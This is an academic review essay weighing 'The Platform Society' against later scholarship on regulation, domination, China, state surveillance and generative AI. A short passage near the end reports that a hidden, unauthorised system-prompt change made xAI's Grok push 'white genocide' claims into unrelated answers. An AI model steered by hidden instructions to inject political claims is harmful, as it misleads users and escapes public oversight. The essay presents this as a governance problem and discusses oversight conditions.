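Cammaerts and Mansell (2020), in *Digital Platform Policy and Regulation*, adopt the book's definition of a platform but doubt that policy deliberations will do much to divert companies from ever more sophisticated commercial uses of data. Participants in most such deliberations try to balance privacy, free expression and economic growth, and take the business model as given. Finger had complained that the book offers an ethical remedy for a structural problem. Cammaerts and Mansell argue that the structure stays out of the discussion because, when a meeting aims at consensus, it is easy to dismiss as unreasonable anyone who rejects the business model. They point to internet governance after the United Nations' World Summit on the Information Society, where critics complained of "talking shops" and of civil society groups that ended up favouring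 the values of powerful companies or states.

They still want deliberation, held in an independent institution that includes many stakeholders. Drawing on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, they propose "agonistic" debate, in which opponents accept one another as legitimate without pretending to agree, and treat every decision as a temporary compromise. They would put more radical questions on the agenda, such as whether companies may ever design services to infringe privacy for profit, and whether Europe needs public platforms for search and social contact. In Amsterdam, participants in such a debate might have asked whether a private company like Airbnb should control the booking data at all.

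A bolder agenda could help where a government has the power to restrain a company but has not wanted to use it, though it would help less where the government lacks that power. Cammaerts and Mansell consider the argument that individual states cannot force American companies to change, but they put more weight on the priority governments give to economic growth and innovation. That priority has not obviously weakened since 2020, and several of those companies are now also powerful in artificial intelligence.

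### Legitimacy and domination

Taylor (2021), in *Public Actors Without Public Values*, asks what entitles a company to act on a whole population. She mentions van Dijck only in passing, but her argument bears on any plan that treats companies as partners. She argues that companies acting on the public at this scale may have to meet the public sector's standards of legitimacy, and that obeying the law is not enough.

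Some companies gain this kind of power as government contractors. In South Africa, Cash Paymaster Services distributed welfare payments and used the data it gathered to help its sister companies sell things to the recipients. Those companies took payment directly from the recipients' welfare accounts. A court case exposed corrupt practices, but the company kept its contract because the country depended on it for the payments.

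Other companies reach whole populations without any contract. Google and Apple did so in 2020, when they used their control of almost all smartphone operating systems to provide the technology for Covid-19 contact-tracing apps. Taylor considers such cases the hardest to regulate, because the companies act entirely on their own initiative.

In hybrid cases, a government lets a company into public services but declines to regulate what it does there. In 2019 the British government allowed Amazon to use National Health Service material to give health advice through its voice assistant, Alexa, and to develop new products. The health service received no payment and had no control over how Amazon used the material. The health department kept parts of the contract secret to protect Amazon's commercial interests.

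Taylor judges such cases using the concept of domination, which has three conditions that she takes from the political theorist Frank Lovett: one party is more powerful, the other depends on it, and the powerful party can act arbitrarily. The powerful party need not do any harm. Hoeksema (2025), in *A Republican Perspective on Digital Domination*, illustrates this with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk could suspend or restore accounts and redesign the site without having to consider users' interests, which Hoeksema finds troubling whether or not one likes his decisions.

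This suggests a way to assess the €20 fare without a theory of value. Even if everyone agrees that €5 is a fair fee, the platform dominates a driver who has no comparable source of work if it can raise the fee to €7 tomorrow or close the driver's account without giving a reason. A regulator can check those facts without first deciding whether cheap rides matter more than drivers' incomes, so the test avoids some of the difficulty of ranking public values.

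Taylor also gives a reason to be careful about treating users as partners. She borrows the philosopher Jean Hampton's distinction between endorsing an authority and cooperating with it for lack of a reasonable alternative. US research she cites found that people thought the responses open to them were meaningless against corporate power. If so, the fact that millions of people use a platform is weak evidence that they accept its rules.

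Taylor wants governments to answer for what happens to data that affect whole populations, and independent watchdogs to examine the companies. But her own evidence shows that governments often keep their arrangements with companies secret. In 2019, Frontex, the European Union's border agency, received a request for documents about projects that used big data to study migration. It identified 28 and withheld 27 to protect commercial interests. Holding the companies to public-sector standards would not have helped much there, because a public body withheld the documents.

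### Regulators and capture

Moss argues in *Digital Regulation and Questions of Legitimacy* (2025) that handing the task to an independent regulator does not remove the problem. He is discussing regulators such as Ofcom, which enforces Britain's Online Safety Act, rather than criticising the book. Ofcom expects companies to support its rules more readily if they share the purpose of regulation and find it fair. Moss warns that this closeness makes the regulator more likely to be captured, that is, to favour the companies or adopt their view of the world. Companies already dominate many consultations because they can supply the kinds of evidence that regulators value most.

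Moss does not want politicians to take over, since they usually lack the expertise and could threaten free speech. He wants regulators to explain their decisions, including the compromises behind them, in terms the public can follow. He also wants citizens to be able to question those explanations, for example in assemblies whose members are chosen partly by lot. Helberger and colleagues also call for open and inclusive deliberation, so Moss's warning applies most to deals that officials and companies make in private. He supports his warning about the risk of capture with research on regulation in general, and does not measure how far companies have captured any particular regulator.

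### What European enforcement could show

The European Union's platform laws can be used to test these arguments because they set legal duties but also allow companies to negotiate with the European Commission. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act. Meta's case concerned the choice it gave Facebook and Instagram users between accepting personalised advertising and paying for a subscription. The fines show that the Commission is willing to punish large companies, but not whether those companies changed their behaviour, and a company as profitable as Meta could treat a fine as a business expense.

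Helberger and colleagues would have a good case if companies had redesigned their services after talks with the Commission and before any penalty, and if independent researchers could confirm that users were better off. Changes that came only after fines or court orders would favour binding rules over negotiation. Cammaerts and Mansell's doubts would be justified if Meta satisfied the Commission but kept collecting as much information about its users as before. They would be too pessimistic if large numbers of Europeans chose less tracking and Meta's business came to depend less on tracking.

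Taylor would want to know whether outsiders gained any lasting power over the companies. Under the Digital Services Act, users can challenge account suspensions before independent bodies, and approved researchers can request data from the largest platforms. Her argument would gain support if companies ignored those bodies' decisions or delayed releasing data until it was useless. Showing capture would require comparing what companies asked for in meetings with what the Commission later decided, especially where it softened a demand without publishing its reasons.

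Evidence on labour will take longer, because member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the platform work directive into national law and its effects on drivers are not yet visible. Witzak (2026), in *A window of opportunity at risk*, sees the directive as a chance for governments to go beyond its minimum standards, but thinks that chance is at risk in Germany. Useful measures of the directive's effect will be how many drivers become employees and what they earn per hour afterwards. If platforms avoid the rules by hiring drivers through subcontractors and hourly pay stays the same, van Rosmalen's doubts about the directive will have been justified.

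## Whether the framework holds for China, for state power and for generative AI

In the European cases, governments are separate from the companies and could restrain them. The framework assumes the same separation, because it treats the state, the market and civil society as distinct parties that negotiate. Research on China suggests that this assumption doesn't hold everywhere. Western governments' use of platforms to watch their own citizens also casts doubt on it. Generative AI raises the further question of whether the companies involved are still running platforms.

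### China

*The Platform Society* acknowledges its geographical limits. *A defesa de valores públicos na sociedade de plataforma* (Pecini, 2019), a Brazilian review, reports that the book's first chapter ends with a sketch of the world's platforms. Most infrastructural platforms are American, China has its own ecosystem, and almost none come from Latin America or Africa. American companies resist government intervention and neglect civil society, while the Chinese government indirectly controls Chinese companies and gives civil society a subordinate role. Van Dijck, Poell and de Waal then concentrate on American platforms in the United States and Europe. They return to China in an epilogue, where they describe Europe as squeezed between two rival models of society and dependent on the platforms of both.

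In *De-Westernizing Platform Studies*, Davis and Xiao (2021) praise *The Platform Society* for its careful analysis but count only 12 mentions of the Chinese companies Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. They find one mention of Baidu, in a note, in van Dijck's *The Culture of Connectivity*. These counts are weak evidence against *The Platform Society*, because Chinese platforms are not the book's stated subject. Their argument about the word "platform" is more serious. They point out that Silicon Valley companies favoured the word because it helped them claim legal protections and avoid obligations, whereas the Chinese word, *pingtai*, suggests a stage or balcony where people gather. This difference is a reason to check whether a theory built around the English word also fits Chinese companies, although it does not change how an app handles data.

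The three mechanisms fit China fairly well. Davis and Xiao accept that Chinese and Western platforms share a business model based on extracting and controlling data. Tencent's WeChat, which has more than a billion monthly users in China, combines messaging, payments, shopping, food delivery and medical appointments. It also hosts over a million "mini-programs", many run by other companies. The mini-programs can use a person's WeChat information, and the data they generate flow back to Tencent. In the book's terms, this is datafication, and the companies behind the mini-programs are complementors.

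The book's account of platforms spreading into established institutions fits China less well. Chinese platforms developed in a country with fewer shops, weaker supply chains and fewer personal computers. Davis and Xiao quote O'Regan and Li, who describe Alibaba as "making a market where there was none", while Amazon took over existing markets. It makes less sense to ask which older institution a platform has weakened when the platform built the market itself.

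The role of the state differs most. Large Chinese media companies routinely have a government affairs department, and Tencent's chief executive, Pony Ma, was a member of the National People's Congress when Davis and Xiao wrote. Alibaba helped to develop Xuexi Qiangguo, an app launched in 2019 that carries news about the Communist Party and President Xi Jinping and scores users on their engagement. Party members have to use the app, and some schools and workplaces require high scores. The app collects data and steers behaviour much as a commercial platform does, but its main purpose is political, which a definition based on monetising data leaves out.

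The book's main recommendation, government intervention, is awkward to apply in China. In *The platformization of Chinese Society*, De Kloet, Poell and colleagues (2019) include the book among works that call for such intervention from a "universal perspective". They welcome that call in the United States and Europe but find it "problematic, if not ironic" in China, where the government already intervenes everywhere. This is partly self-criticism, because Thomas Poell also co-wrote the book, which had come out only a year earlier. Poell and his colleagues also question the link between platforms and capitalism, because they find it hard to call China a capitalist society. They want to use the Chinese case to revise the theory instead of treating China as an exception to it.

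Later work has revised the idea of platformization itself. Wu (2026), in *The politics of platformization*, traces the Chinese term *pingtaihua* to public administration, where it was a way of governing before officials applied it to regulating private platforms. The influence ran from the state to the companies, the reverse of the book's account. Yuan and Zhao (2025), in *Neither "Platformization" Nor "Infrastructuralization"*, also study government as a platform in China. The direction of influence is therefore an open question when the framework is applied to China.

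Public values are also harder to identify in China. Davis and Xiao report 80 per cent support for Sesame Credit, a scoring system that an Alibaba subsidiary developed in response to a government call. Support was highest among young, affluent and well-educated users. These findings could mean that many Chinese people rank security and convenience above privacy, or that people are careful about what they tell a pollster.

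### Whether a declared scope is enough

Van Dijck, Poell and de Waal answer the complaint about coverage by stating their scope, because nobody has to study every country. Stating it helps them less where they word their claims generally. In the passage Pecini quotes, they define a platform society as one whose traffic increasingly runs through a "global online platform ecosystem", in the singular, although they describe two ecosystems later in the same chapter. They are more careful in the epilogue, where they write of "platform societies".

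Van Dijck has continued to write of "platform societies" in the plural. *Governing trust in European platform societies* (van Dijck, 2021) deals specifically with Europe's dependence on American companies and, to a lesser degree, on Chinese ones. In the introduction to the 2025 Utrecht volume, van Dijck and colleagues describe the book as "clearly set within a European context" and ask about good governance only in "organized democracies". Poell concedes more in *Global perspectives on platforms and cultural production* (Poell, Duffy and colleagues, 2025), which states that central concepts in that field "bear the imprint of Western institutions, cultural practices, and ideals". Announcing a narrower scope cannot fix that problem, because the concepts stay the same.

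Values differ even if the argument is limited to the West. Van Dijck discusses Plantin's study of the radio equipment in 5G phone networks. To its advocates, "open" equipment meant more control for network operators over their own infrastructure. The American government used the word to present its systems as trustworthy and those of the Chinese manufacturer Huawei as suspect. In the European Union, home to Huawei's competitors Ericsson and Nokia, it meant open competition between standards without state subsidies.

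Pecini, writing from Rio de Janeiro, is more generous about the book's European perspective. He calls it "explicit and intentional" and thinks it encourages readers to consider what is peculiar to their own regions. One of the book's examples is Brazilian: São Paulo's 2016 proposal to charge ride companies by the kilometre, which would have let the city set lower charges for poor districts or for carrying disabled passengers. But Pecini has a reservation about the book's treatment of journalistic ethics, because corporate news organisations have recently taken sides and influenced democratic processes. Readers who remember the press that way will find it less obvious that society loses something when platforms weaken newspapers' authority.

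### Governments that use the data

Governments can use platform data for surveillance as well as regulate the companies that hold it. Davis and Xiao write that American platforms' relationship with the state is "largely obscured", because companies such as Alphabet and Amazon serve security and police agencies without publicising it. In China the relationship is more direct. The government requires platforms to monitor conversations, and WeChat asks new users for a valid phone number, which makes them easier to identify. Davis and Xiao do not direct this point at van Dijck, but it implies a criticism of her framework. If governments are to guard public values, the framework must also account for how they use platform data themselves.

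Van Dijck's 2014 article "Datafication, dataism and dataveillance" discussed Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. But the three mechanisms in the 2018 book mainly describe what companies do. A security agency that demands someone's messages benefits from datafication, but it need not trade or rank anything. The book's definition of a platform partly accommodates such an agency, because it counts public bodies among the users.

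In the 2025 introduction, van Dijck and colleagues write that most governments, "China being an exception", can no longer direct technology alone and depend on a few companies for platforms, data, chips and servers. This may well be true, but losing some control over technology does not necessarily weaken state surveillance. A government that rents servers from Amazon may still know far more about its citizens than it did when it ran its own machines. China is also not a clear-cut exception, because Davis and Xiao describe Chinese companies testing the limits that the state sets, and note that Western finance was crucial to the growth of Chinese platforms.

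In the same volume, Machiko Kanetake examines how the European Union controls spyware exports. As van Dijck and colleagues summarise the chapter, the EU uses rules for "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military applications. This field of law developed to limit military risks and does not deal adequately with human rights in the countries that receive the software. Negotiation seems unlikely to help, because the people at risk live outside the EU and have no part in its talks with exporters. The three mechanisms don't help much either, since one party sells spyware to another without a multisided market.

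Another chapter, by van Schie and co-authors, is about scoring Dutch welfare recipients for fraud. Claimants cannot switch to another welfare authority the way a passenger who dislikes Uber may switch to another app. The concept of domination, which Taylor applied to companies, applies here unchanged, and the only condition in doubt is whether the authority can act arbitrarily. The advice that governments should anchor public values is less useful when it is a government that needs to be restrained.

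Negotiation can limit what a state learns. Van Dijck describes a study by Judith Simon and Gernot Rieder of Germany's Covid-19 warning app, whose developers weighed central data storage against a decentralised design. Germany chose the decentralised design, which gave the authorities less information about who had met whom. Citizens could follow that debate because it took place in public before the app existed, but they have no chance to negotiate when a company works secretly for a security agency.

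### Generative AI and the companies behind it

Most of the book's examples are services that connect people or rank what others have posted, whereas generative AI, the technology behind ChatGPT, produces the text or image itself. Törnberg and Uitermark (2026) argue in *From the platform society to the AI society* that the platform society of the 2010s is giving way to an "AI society". They see the change as uneven and incomplete, and they think AI can be understood only in relation to the platforms it grew out of. Their essay is conceptual and uses no new data, so its claims still need testing.

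People stay on a social network largely because their friends are there, but they can use a chatbot whether or not their friends do. Törnberg and Uitermark expect them to stay with one chatbot because their documents, memories and habits of reasoning build up as they work with it, which they call "cognitive lock-in". In a social media thread about the essay, Törnberg suggested that such dependence "may be even harder to escape" than the pull of a network.

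There are reasons to doubt that prediction. A user can put the same question to two chatbots in a minute, but she can't move all her friends from Facebook to Mastodon by herself. It would be good evidence of lock-in if people stayed with a worse or more expensive chatbot and left in larger numbers once they could take their stored history with them. One of the essay's cases is suggestive: when OpenAI withdrew its 4o model, many users protested that they had become attached to it.

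If Törnberg and Uitermark are right, the book's account of commodification needs some revision, because a chatbot subscription is an ordinary sale to one customer rather than a multisided market. The multisided model applies again if a chatbot recommends products and sellers pay for the referral. Törnberg and Uitermark themselves include ChatGPT's shopping prompts among their examples.

The underlying infrastructure has changed much less. Van der Vlist, Helmond and Ferrari (2024), in *Big AI*, divide AI into infrastructure, models and applications, and find that Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell all three through their cloud services. They compare the spread of AI across industries to the platformization that van Dijck, Poell and de Waal described. In 2023 the three companies together had about 65 per cent of the cloud market. Microsoft had invested $11 billion in OpenAI and was its exclusive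 cloud provider. Anthropic, another AI developer, had made Google its preferred provider, and Amazon offered Anthropic's Claude models on its cloud.

Van der Vlist and colleagues also measured how many of the 852 products and services on the three clouds' product pages mentioned AI or machine learning. The share was 49.2 per cent for Google, 36.8 per cent for Microsoft and 9 per cent for Amazon. These figures are weak evidence of dependence, because Amazon had the lowest share and the largest cloud business. The investments and cloud contracts are much better evidence. Some of those arrangements have since changed. OpenAI now also buys computing power from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, so it has more suppliers but still relies on other companies' data centres. The cloud companies in turn rely on chips from Nvidia, which is not one of the book's Big Five.

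More recent work also argues for continuity. In *The platformisation of artificial intelligence and the persistence of platform power*, published in the same journal as Törnberg and Uitermark's essay, Helmond and van der Vlist ask whether generative AI is replacing platforms or extending them, and stress that platform power persists as AI itself becomes a platform. Helmond (2026), in *The Platformization of Everything*, uses two examples: Suncatcher, Google's plan for AI infrastructure in space, and the retirement of Facebook's Like button. Helmond sees the button's retirement as a sign that platforms keep changing how they expand. The book used the button on outside websites to illustrate datafication, so its retirement makes that example dated but does not refute the concept. Helmond and van der Vlist co-edited the 2025 volume with van Dijck, so they are close to the framework.

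In an interview for Utrecht University's *What are platforms?*, Helmond counts ChatGPT as a platform, which she defines as a system that connects different groups and sets the conditions for their interactions. Whether ChatGPT meets that definition depends on who uses it. A business that builds a product on OpenAI's models resembles the book's complementors, because it reaches its customers on terms that OpenAI sets. A student asking for help with an essay is not interacting with another user. The case for treating ChatGPT as a platform is therefore much stronger for the business than for the student.

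### From ranking to writing

The move from prediction to generation is a problem for the concept of selection, because a chatbot composes a new answer instead of ranking existing posts, and one person's question usually has no visible effect on what others see. The hospital app Streams raised a similar difficulty.

Törnberg and Uitermark are more concerned with the effect on research. Scholars who once depended on platforms for data may now depend on a company's model for part of the interpretation. If the company changes the model, other researchers may be unable to repeat the study. They also warn against "synthetic social science", in which researchers survey models instead of people. A 2025 study by Törnberg, Nicolò Pagan and others provides some evidence on this. They prompted nine models to imitate users of X, Bluesky and Reddit, and a classifier could tell the models' posts from human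 ones with 70 to 80 per cent accuracy. Models have improved since then, but a convincing post would still not show that a model's survey answers match the opinions of the person it imitates.

*From the Platform Society to the AI Society*, a preprint by Törnberg and Uitermark, makes a political argument about alignment, which means making a model behave as its developer intends. Developers do this by choosing training data, training the model further, writing hidden instructions called system prompts, and setting content policies. In the abstract, Törnberg and Uitermark describe a move from shaping visibility to shaping "what can be said, thought, and imagined". They don't measure what people can think or imagine, so that part of the claim is speculative.

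A narrower version is easier to support. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. Musk could decide whose posts people saw on Twitter, but a few hidden lines in Grok's prompt changed the answers the service itself gave.

The framework's emphasis on public values suits this problem well, because aligning a model involves deciding which values it should follow. Finger's questions about which values, and whose, therefore apply here too. Outsiders also have less information about generative AI than about social media. *The erosion of public space in the platform society* (2025) describes the rules inside generative AI tools as industrial secrets that the public cannot know in detail. The Digital Services Act gives researchers access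 to platform data, but Törnberg and Uitermark find no equivalent for language models in the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence.

In the 2025 volume, Fabian Ferrari proposes three conditions for democratic oversight of generative AI, which van Dijck and colleagues list as analytical observability, public inspectability and technical modifiability. Modifiability is probably the hardest to achieve. An outsider who could read Grok's system prompt might have spotted the change, and the company could reverse it in minutes. But correcting a bias from the training data may require retraining the model, which few organisations can do without renting computers from Amazon, Microsoft or Google.
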